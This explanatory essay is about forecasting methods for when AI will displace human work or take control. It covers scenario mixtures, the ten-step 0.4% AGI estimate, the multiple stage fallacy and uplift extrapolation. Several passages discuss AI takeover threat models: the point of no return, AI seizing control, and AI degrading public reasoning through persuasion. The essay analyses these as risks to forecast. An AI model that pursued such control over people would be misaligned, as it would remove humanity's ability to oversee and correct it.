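# How to combine scenario probabilities into a forecast date for AI displacing humans

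## What is being dated and how scenario probabilities yield a date

Forecasts of AI displacing humans are estimates of when artificial intelligence (AI) will take over from people, either in doing work or in deciding what happens in the world. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and bloggers make these forecasts, with dates ranging from next year to the next century. Much of that spread reflects disagreement about the technology, but some arises because forecasters are dating different events or treating possible interruptions differently. Governments may slow AI down, or a war or a depression may halt the work for years. Developers may also succeed at alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or humanity intend, in which case people would stay in charge even after very capable AI arrives.

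Forecasters can turn scenario probabilities into a date in at least four ways. They can multiply the probabilities of all the steps that must go right, forecast as if nothing slows AI down, pool the views of many people, or start from one milestone and add the expected gaps to the later ones. All four methods use the same small piece of probability theory, and they work only if the event is clearly defined.

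### Four events under one name

"AI displacing humans" can mean that AI is able to do most work, or that it actually does most work, which is economic displacement. It can also mean that humanity has passed the point of no return, after which humans could no longer stop AI from taking control if it tried. Or it can mean that AI has taken control, so that AI systems rather than people decide the course of events, and people cannot reverse this.

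Surveys mostly ask about ability. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group was asked when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suspect that the framing explains much of the gap, and that some respondents pictured adoption despite the instruction. A re-analysis that merged the two questions, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, put the median expert's probability at 20% by 2048 and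 80% by 2103.

Definitions matter even more to people who expect powerful AI soon. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that changing the definition can double or triple someone's median forecast when it is only a few years out. Cotra distinguishes three thresholds for any economic sector. At adequacy, AI can just barely keep the sector going without humans. At parity, removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the humans. At supremacy, removing the humans would raise output, as it already does in chess. Cotra thinks that once AI reaches supremacy in the whole chain that produces AI, from mines and power plants to chips, taking over the world would be trivial for AI systems that tried.

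When AI will be able to do the work is a separate question from when it will actually do it, and estimates of the delay between the two vary enormously. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, a list of forecasts published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives 2034 as the median date for its arrival. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within three years of AGI's arrival, and a 50% chance that it will within ten. He estimates that the personal computer took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them.

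Economists expect displacement to be slower still. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and told respondents that this concerned capability, not deployment. Even in that scenario, the economists forecast that US labour-force participation would fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050. More than half of American adults would still have a job or be looking for one twenty years after machines could do most work. This shows how far apart a careful respondent can place AI's ability to do most work and its displacement of humans, even if the forecast may be hard to believe.

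The distinction between the point of no return and AI control goes back at least to 2020, when the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew it in an essay, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that the date that matters for anyone trying to prevent a takeover is when prevention stops being possible. That may be years before AI is in firm political control and ordering humans about, which is how people usually picture a takeover. Suppose a superhuman system is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it and competitors are about to release their own. Conquest might take years, but the outcome would already be settled. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion has damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. In that case the point of no return comes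 before AI can do most work. Alexander expects AGI to come first, with even odds that the point of no return follows within ten years and a 25% chance that it takes more than fifty.

### Mode, median and interval

A date distribution spreads a forecaster's probability over the years in which the event might happen. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The 80% interval runs from the date when that chance reaches 10% to the date when it reaches 90%.

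These can differ a good deal, as the philosopher Toby Ord showed in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) with a distribution that Kokotajlo then held. It concerned Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. (Ord's own distribution is broader.)

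The median comes later than the mode because the distribution is skewed. The event cannot happen in the past, so the distribution is cut off on the left, while on the right it trails off for decades. Each year after the peak is less likely than the peak year, but there are many such years, and in Kokotajlo's forecast they held 73% of the probability. The cumulative probability therefore reaches 50% only after the peak. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, gave a more specific explanation for the long tail in a reply to a reader. Growth in computing power and human research labour is slower the further out one projects, which spreads a late arrival over more years. Alexander's forecast has the same shape, with a modal year of 2031 for AGI, a median of 2034, and a 25% chance that it comes after 2045.

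Kokotajlo's figures are now out of date. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Confusing a mode with a median has already led to false news reports. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the group behind the scenario *AI 2027* had pushed its dates back. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the Washington Post had compared the group's old *most likely* year with Kokotajlo's new *median*. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030, but part of the reported delay was the difference between a mode and a median. Forecasts of different events also get mixed up. The group's own history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians includes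 a November 2020 forecast of the point of no return.

### From scenarios to one probability

A conditional forecast applies only if some assumption holds, such as no deliberate slowdown. An unconditional forecast covers every scenario, weighted by its probability. Many of the best-known dates are conditional, but readers often miss the condition because it is in small print. A footnote at the end of Alexander's list excludes nuclear war and an international pause on AI research. The same list gives a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return, so Alexander's all-things-considered dates are presumably later than the listed ones. The AI Futures Project had not settled internally whether its forecasts assumed no slowdown until August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that some of the group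 had assumed no slowdown while their documentation implied the opposite, and makes all their forecasts from then on conditional on progress "as fast as is technically feasible". Grace and colleagues included an assumption of no major disruption to science in their question about tasks but not in the one about occupations, and they list this difference among the possible causes of the 69-year gap.

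To get from conditional forecasts to an unconditional one, a forecaster needs a set of scenarios that do not overlap and that cover every possibility. Write *T* for the date of the event and *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on for the scenarios. Then

$$P(T \le t) = \sum_i P(S_i) \times P(T \le t \mid S_i)$$

A scenario mixture multiplies the chance of arrival by year *t* within each scenario by the chance of that scenario, then adds up the results to get the overall chance of arrival by *t*. Karger and colleagues collected the inputs for one by asking people for unconditional forecasts of the economy, the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecasts conditional on each. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress.

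An invented example with three scenarios shows the arithmetic. "Arrival" here means AI able to do most work.

| Scenario | Chance of scenario | Arrival by 2035, in that scenario | Arrival by 2050, in that scenario | Contribution by 2035 | Contribution by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted progress | 60% | 50% | 80% | 30% | 48% |
| Pause | 30% | 10% | 50% | 3% | 15% |
| Setback (war, pandemic, depression or collapse) | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.5% | 2% |
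| Mixture | 100% | | | 33.5% | 65% |

A forecaster who ignores the pause and setback scenarios would give a 50% chance by 2035, which is too high. Multiplying that 50% by the 60% probability of the remaining scenario and stopping there gives a figure that is too low, because it assumes AI could never arrive in the other two scenarios. The error is small by 2035 (30% instead of 33.5%) but large by 2050 (48% instead of 65%), because the forecaster in this invented example expects most pauses to end.

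The mixture passes 50% somewhere between 2035 and 2050. If the probability builds up evenly over those years, the median is about 2043.

The median of the combined forecast is about 2043, but averaging the scenarios' median dates can give a very different year. The median is 2035 under uninterrupted progress and 2050 under the pause. Under the setback, the probability of arrival reaches only 20% by 2050, so the median is some later year that can't be determined from the table. If that year is 2100, the weighted average of the three medians is 2046. If it is 2300, the average is 2066, even though the combined median and the chances of arrival by 2035 and by 2050 are the same in both cases. If AI never arrives in most setback worlds, that scenario has no median and the average doesn't exist.

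Averaging dates can produce a year in which the forecast event has no chance of happening. If AI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2080, the average date is 2050 and the median is 2030.

Statisticians have studied a related choice, how to combine several experts' distributions, and there the answer is less clear. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compares averaging the experts' probabilities with averaging their quantiles (a median is one quantile), and proves that averaging quantiles always gives the narrower distribution. A narrower distribution can be an advantage when the experts are all making noisy estimates of one quantity, but often it isn't. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* draws on 49 sets of expert judgements, and a test at the 5% level rejected the accuracy of averaged quantiles in 28 of them,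 compared with 2 for equally weighted probabilities. The case for averaging dates is weaker still with scenarios. A pause and an uninterrupted race can't both happen, and the width that averaging removes is real uncertainty about which will.

### Events that may never happen

So far the example dates AI able to do most work. Dating AI control requires one more factor, the chance that such AI leads to AI control. Suppose this chance is 20%, again an invented number, and that control follows soon after the AI arrives. Then the chance of AI control by 2050 is 65% × 20% = 13%. This calculation applies the same risk to every scenario. If a pause gave alignment researchers enough time to halve the risk, each row would have to be multiplied by its own risk before summing, with 10% in the pause row and 20% in the others, and the total would drop to 11.5%.

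On these numbers, AI control has no median date. Even if AI were certain to arrive eventually, the chance of control would level off at 20% and never reach 50%. No event that is less than 50% likely ever to happen has a median date. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a patient may die of something else first, and they report cumulative incidence, which *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* describes as the probability of having had the event by a given time without a competing event before it.

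A forecaster asked when such an event will happen can correctly answer in two ways. One is to give a probability by a date (13% by 2050). The other is to give a date conditional on the event ever happening. Suppose arrival is 80% likely ever to happen, so that control is 16% likely ever to happen. Half of that 16% has accumulated by about 2038. "If AI ever takes control, the median date is 2038" and "there is an 8% chance of AI control by 2038" are then both correct statements of the same forecast. A headline that used the first without its "if" would be badly misleading.

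Some real surveys now ask in this two-part way. In spring 2026 a standing panel of experts and proven forecasters answered a question about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Readers will be inclined to take away "AGI by 2050, even odds". But multiplying the two parts gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the medians of two questions need not belong to the same expert.)

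For AGI, the correction changes the date by years, because the experts think AGI will probably come. For later events, people disagree about whether there is a date at all. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate over when AI could keep itself going if every human died. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen.

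## Multiplying the steps that must all go right

An event that needs ten things to go right is less likely than the least likely of the ten. Forecasters who extrapolate from AI's recent progress can overlook this because they picture the outcome without considering the steps that must come first. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten necessary steps, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied these estimates to get 0.4%.

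Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI and had won prizes in several forecasting competitions, and Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They entered an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the probability at roughly 10% to 45%. Neither man was hostile to AI, and the result surprised them too.

### A demanding definition

The contest asked about AI that can quickly and cheaply learn nearly every valuable task, at about what a human costs or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must be working at scale by the start of 2043. They set the price at $25 an hour, including the cost of running the AI, a share of its training cost, and a robot body where the job needs one. They called this "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from weaker kinds.

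An AI as intelligent as a person that advises governments and writes bestsellers would not meet that bar if it cost a fortune to run. Robots that could do most manual work but cost more than low-paid people would also fall short, as would AI that could cheaply do half of all human work. Sanders said in a discussion of the paper that he would have given higher odds on a looser definition, such as AI as smart as humans. Alexander's median of 2034 for AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs doesn't directly contradict the 0.4%, because that milestone requires neither robots nor deployment.

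### The ten steps

The calculation rests on the chain rule of probability. If the event happens exactly when all of the steps *A*₁ to *A*₁₀ happen, then

$$P(\text{event}) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_{10} \mid A_1, \dots, A_9)$$

This holds whether or not the steps are independent, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier successes.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given earlier steps | Running product | Main ground for the estimate |
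|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | Fast progress, but no known recipe |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | Many skills take years of practice in sequence |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | Requires a fall of about 100,000-fold |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% | Robot bodies are far worse than human ones, but improving |
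| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 1.06% | Easy or nearly impossible, depending on how much computing AGI needs |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% | Threats to jobs and national security push governments to act |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% | Early AGIs may advise slowing down |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% | 40% chance of severe war, 75% chance that it delays AGI past the deadline |
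| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% | 5% risk from natural pandemics and 5% from engineered ones |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.40% | 10% chance of a depression, half of them serious enough |

The running-cost step lowers the combined probability the most. Earlier estimates, including Cotra's, put the human brain's computation as low as 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised this about a thousandfold because researchers had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single biological neuron. They raised it another hundredfold because a neuron performs about 100 computations a second to determine whether to fire, although it fires only about once. This brings the estimate to 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. An optimistic 2023 price for Nvidia's best chip was $2.50 an hour for 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so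 that much computing would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

They expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times more cost-effective in time, so the remaining factor of a thousand or so would have to come from better software. They put 80% on AGI needing between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as much computing as a brain, and combined this spread with a spread for hardware progress to get 16%.

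The 40% for fast learning reflects a concern that AI may have to practise some skills one attempt at a time. An AI chef that has to learn from each soufflé before baking the next can't bake a hundred any faster than a person can. Some skilled jobs take people twenty or thirty years of this kind of learning, so AI that learned only at a human pace might not yield trained chemists and lawyers until about 2073, even if it existed before 2043. Simulations, large collections of recordings of people at work, or many copies practising in parallel could shorten this, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that any of them would work across the whole economy in time.

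For chips and power, they gave equal weight to seven levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to more than a billion. The odds of meeting the need fell from 98% at the lowest level to under 1% at the highest, with an average of 46%.

### Where the 0.4% comes from

The first five steps are about technology and production, and the last five are about nothing getting in the way. Multiplied separately, they give

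$$0.60 \times 0.40 \times 0.16 \times 0.60 \times 0.46 \approx 1.06\%$$

$$0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 37.7\%$$

The forecast is low almost entirely because of the first product. Someone who thought that wars, pandemics, depressions and regulation posed no threat would still arrive at a probability of about 1%.

A forecaster who is optimistic about the technology would get a different result. The calculation below uses higher probabilities for the first five steps and the same 37.7% for the rest.

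| Each technical step | All five technical steps | After derailment risks | Percentage points lost to derailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 1.06% | 0.40% | 0.7 |
| 90% | 59% | 22% | 37 |
| 100% | 100% | 38% | 62 |

Derailment reduces the probability left after the technical steps by about 62%, however large or small that probability is. If it is already close to zero, misjudging the risk of derailment, such as by war, hardly changes the forecast. For a forecaster who gives each technical step 90%, that risk is the largest remaining uncertainty.

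But that optimist shouldn't use the 37.7% unchanged. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years, so a delay of a few years would be enough to miss the deadline. They told readers who expect it within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially. Halving all five risks would raise the chance of avoiding them to 64%, and the 22% would become 38%.

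A rerun of the calculation for 2100 makes the same point. Because there is so much more time, it omits the fast-learning step and uses higher probabilities for most of the others, giving a total of 41%. The chance of derailment falls from 62% to 28%, even though the extra 57 years leave room for many more wars and depressions, because a lost decade no longer matters much. Each product gives the probability by only one deadline, so to get a forecast date, a forecaster has to repeat the calculation for other deadlines and find where the probability passes 50%. On these numbers, that happens after 2100, if at all.

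### The multiple stage fallacy

Multiplying enough numbers below one always gives a small answer. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called the misuse of this fact the "multiple stage fallacy". His main example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and put Trump's chances at 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had already passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put that chance at 74%.

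Yudkowsky thinks the main fault is that forecasters don't condition enough on the earlier steps having succeeded. A candidate who has won four surprising victories is probably stronger than the forecaster believed, so the estimate for the fifth should be higher. Even people who know this rule find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than experiencing one.

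Averaging each step's probability across scenarios before multiplying can make a forecast much too low. A forecaster might give equal odds to two views of AI. If progress is hard, each of five steps has a 40% chance of success, and the chance that all five succeed is about 1%. If progress is easy, each step has a 90% chance, and the chance that all five succeed is 59%. The forecaster's overall probability should be the average of 1% and 59%, which is 30%. Averaging the step probabilities first gives 65% per step, and multiplying five of those together gives only 12%. This is too low because each success is evidence for the easy view, so if the first four steps succeed, the fifth has an 88% chance rather than 65%.

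Yudkowsky also thought that people are reluctant to write down extreme probabilities, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence. If ten steps should each get 97%, the probability of all ten is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% will calculate 11%. The remaining fault is to ignore alternative routes, and so treat a step as necessary when there was another way around it.

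Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds of reviving people frozen after death. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each estimate assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he thought the alternative routes to revival were far less likely than the main one. He conceded that it is hard to put oneself in the position of having seen several surprising successes, and that his first version had included so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

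Kaufman still defended the technique. Businesses routinely estimate what share of potential customers will buy by multiplying the shares that get through each stage, and he said this works much better than guessing the final figure. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research project, commented on one of his Facebook posts that the project's top forecasters used the method all the time. These are good reasons not to call the method itself a fallacy, but they are weaker support for using it to forecast AGI. A business can measure how many customers pass each stage and correct its estimates, while AGI forecasters have no past cases of these ten steps to check theirs against.

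Allyn-Feuer and Sanders devoted several pages to the problem and said they had conditioned their estimates properly. The estimates assume a world that builds chip factories and power plants far faster than they would otherwise expect, and that faces higher risks of war and regulation because AGI is visibly coming. They also said they had allowed for alternative routes by keeping the steps generic, and that they had firmly assumed only that AGI would run on ordinary semiconductor chips. They cited the 41% for 2100 as evidence that the framework can produce high probabilities.

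It can, but some of the numbers for 2043 look as if they weren't conditioned far enough. The depression estimate is based on one depression in 200 years of American history, but it is applied to a world in which AI is about to do most work. Most of the war estimate concerns Taiwan, which made 92% of the most advanced chips in 2019. Yet the war step comes after a step in which the world has massively expanded chip production, and some of the new factories would presumably be outside Taiwan. When a critic pointed this out, the authors accepted that they might have been too anchored to today's distribution of chip production.

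People who argue that AGI is likely can make the opposite mistake by listing many separate routes to it and adding up the chances. If there are ten mutually exclusive routes and each has a 3% chance, the total is 30%, but someone who overrates each by five percentage points gets 80%. Usually they don't write down the sum and just say that AGI could happen in many ways. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders came close to admitting how arbitrary such lists are. They described 22 possible futures, two of them with transformative AGI, which suggests a neutral starting guess of 9%. They pointed out that someone who listed twenty futures with it and two without would start at 91%.

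### Whether AGI requires peace

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection when he asked Sanders whether a war between China and Taiwan would make AGI impossible. If war would only make AGI harder, AGI could still arrive by 2043, so "no war" isn't a required step and multiplying by its probability is a mistake.

Christiano compared the calculation to a sum of five independent quantities, each as likely to be above its average as below. The chance that all five are above average is about 3%, but the chance that their *sum* is above average is 50%, because a high value for one makes up for a low value for another. Similarly, a very efficient algorithm makes up for expensive chips, and an early start makes up for a war.

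Sanders answered that the 70% was never the chance of avoiding war. It was the chance that no war delays AGI beyond the deadline. He was right about this, as the figures behind it show:

$$60\% \times 100\% + 40\% \times 25\% = 70\%$$

The first term covers the worlds without a severe war, and the second covers the worlds where AGI meets the deadline despite one. Together they form a small scenario mixture, so the simple form of the objection fails.

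Christiano's follow-up was harder to answer. If the 70% only records how much a forecast should drop once one thinks about war, then the list ought to include things that would raise the forecast too. Another critic in the same discussion suggested three: an international race like the space race, scientific breakthroughs from an AGI too expensive for ordinary work, and an investment boom. Each might put a world that was going to miss the deadline back on schedule. The full calculation is then

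$$P(\text{on track}) \times P(\text{not derailed}) + P(\text{off track}) \times P(\text{rescued})$$

If each of the three has an independent 5% chance of rescuing such a world, the chance that at least one does is 14%, which raises the total from 0.4% to about 14.5%. At 1% each, the total is 3.3%. The authors replied that they hadn't assigned any probability to such scenarios, and that doing so was very reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

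I wouldn't rely on the 14.5%, which comes almost entirely from three guesses of 5% and may make the opposite mistake. Many of the off-track scenarios would miss 2043 by decades, and a boom wouldn't make up that delay.

 

The critics have the stronger case that 0.4% is too low. The chain rule is sound, and the derailment factors make sense when read as Sanders meant them. But the five technical steps have too much in common for successive estimates of 16% to 60% to be plausible. Leaving out every way to recover from a failed step also matters a great deal when 99% of the probability lies in futures where at least one step fails. Even on the evidence of 2023, a few per cent would have been easier to defend. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do better at accounting for the many futures in which AI is impressive but expensive or scarce, which people tend to overlook when they make a single overall guess.

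### Adjusting a base rate instead

Another entry in the same contest avoided the long product. Its author started from four earlier forecasts, by Joseph Carlsmith (who had himself multiplied steps), Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Tom Davidson, and converted each into a probability of AGI by 2043. Carlsmith's got a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each:

$$0.4 \times 21.9\% + 0.2 \times 58.3\% + 0.2 \times 13.5\% + 0.2 \times 8.2\% \approx 24.8\%$$

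The author then assigned a probability and a weight for importance to each of a few dozen scenarios that would help or hinder AGI. Continued outsourcing to cheap human labour would hinder it, and had a probability of 88% and a weight of 0.7. Robots that can handle food in a kitchen would help, and had a probability of 58% and a weight of 0.4. The adjustments lowered the 24.8% to a median of 13.9%, with a low estimate of 7.0% and a high estimate of 20.7%.

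That is about 35 times the answer from the ten steps, for the same deadline. Some of the gap comes from differing definitions, because this author would also have accepted lasting world economic growth of 6% a year as a sign of AGI. Most of it comes from how the two estimates are calculated. One step at 16% cuts a product to less than a sixth of its value, whereas a headwind lowers a base rate only slightly, and tailwinds can raise it again.

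However, the adjustments are hard to check. A reader can dispute a 70% chance that war doesn't delay AGI, but it is unclear what would make 0.7 the wrong weight for outsourcing. The base rate is also weakly supported. To get 58.3% from Cotra's forecast of 50% by 2040, the author assumed that the probability grows by the same amount every year from 2022, so it would reach 100% in 2058 and keep rising. Starting from other people's forecasts did protect this entry from an extreme answer, and 13.9% was a more sensible number than 0.4% in 2023, though it was based on little evidence.

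### Which estimates 2026 has overtaken

The running-cost estimate has held up worst. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, doing original security research in the process. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model some extra access. The median cost was $168. At $250,000 an hour, the low end of the 2023 price for a brain's worth of computing, $168 would buy about two and a half seconds of that computing. This is only one kind of expert work, and AGI would have to do nearly all work, but the possibility that AGI needs far less computing than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to the brain now deserves much more weight than their 16% suggests.

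They based their doubts about algorithms on walking, driving and radiology, where decades of effort had produced disappointing results. In radiology, AI is now clearly useful, but it still helps radiologists rather than replacing them, as the two authors said in 2023. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it.

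They were more clearly wrong about feedback. They expected that AI which was still expensive or only near human level would do little to speed up its own development, and Sanders and Christiano agreed that this was probably their biggest disagreement. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, November 2026). That affects the odds of every technical step. It also weakens the case for giving fast learning a 40% chance, at least for desk work, where AI can practise in parallel and copy what it has learned. Practising a task like teaching children to swim, an example Sanders used, is still as slow as it was.

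The 60% for robots still looks reasonable. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) described a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, but the step requires cheap robots in enormous numbers. On production, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had wondered whether investors would put $100 billion or more into a single speculative effort. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Money is less of an obstacle than it seemed, although factories and power plants still take years to build.

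If algorithms, fast learning and running cost each rise to 90%, which is generous for learning, and everything else stays the same, the total rises from 0.4% to 7.6%. Production should also rise from 46%, because AI becomes cheap largely by needing fewer chips, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave odds of at least 86% for cases needing a million wafers or fewer. With production at 90% too, the technical steps multiply to 39%. Regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depression then reduce the total to 15%, a drop of 24 points, compared with less than one point in the original calculation.

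## Forecasting the date as if nothing slows AI down

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders lowered their estimate to allow for regulation, war, pandemics and depression. The AI Futures Project has made no such allowance since August 2026. It assumes that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than also guessing how likely various levels of slowdown are. Readers have to correct for interruptions themselves.

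The group admitted that it had been unclear about this until then, so anyone comparing its older dates with its newer ones can't be sure that they are based on the same condition.

### How the model works

The group's main tool is a simulation of AI research. It tracks "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the chips, effective compute has risen tenfold. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

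The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third stage, AI does all AI research, and the simulation estimates how quickly AI improves itself, first to TED-AI and then to superintelligence.

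In the third stage, ideas get harder to find, so each advance takes more research effort, but AI's research taste also improves, so each experiment yields more. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without new chips. Otherwise, the acceleration fades and further progress depends on more computing power. Both outcomes occur across many runs of the simulation with different values for its uncertain inputs. The group acknowledges that many of these inputs are intuitive guesses.

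The date of the Automated Coder depends on how much effective compute it requires, which nobody can observe in advance. Since August 2026, the forecasters have estimated that amount in three ways.

- **Task time horizon.** METR measures how long a coding task AI can complete, counting length by the time a skilled person would need. The forecasters extend this trend until it reaches a length that they think full automation requires. They see large weaknesses here, because it is unclear what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would.
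- **Coding uplift.** This is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The forecasters give it the most weight, since they have a better idea of what uplift full automation would correspond to.
- **Revenue.** The leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extend this relationship to a level of revenue that they would expect from a company that had just automated coding.

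Revenue is the easiest of the three to observe, but its growth rate is unstable. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. The AI Futures forecasters expect growth to slow and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year.

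Each forecaster then gives the three methods weights that add up to one, and the model combines them:

$$P(T \le t) = w_{\text{horizon}} P_{\text{horizon}}(T \le t) + w_{\text{uplift}} P_{\text{uplift}}(T \le t) + w_{\text{revenue}} P_{\text{revenue}}(T \le t)$$

This has the same form as a scenario mixture, but the weights measure trust in each method, and it has no term for a pause or a war.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the inputs for all three. The group conceded that it might have unconsciously steered the results towards its existing views. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the result of the simple version of the uplift method before he set his uplift inputs.

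### The uplift extrapolation

The simple version needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus one. If it doubles every *d* months, then the time until an Automated Coder arrives is

$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U_{\text{needed}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

In August 2026 Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20:

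$$t = 5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{19}{1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

Counting from mid-August 2026, this gives May 2028, the date that the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also shows.

All three inputs are uncertain. For current uplift, Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because a METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought those figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's employees, however, reported an average of 4 in April 2026. The doubling time rests largely on Anthropic surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Taken at face value, they imply a doubling time of two months. The group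 lengthened this to about three and a half because the newer model was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
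| Uplift is only 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

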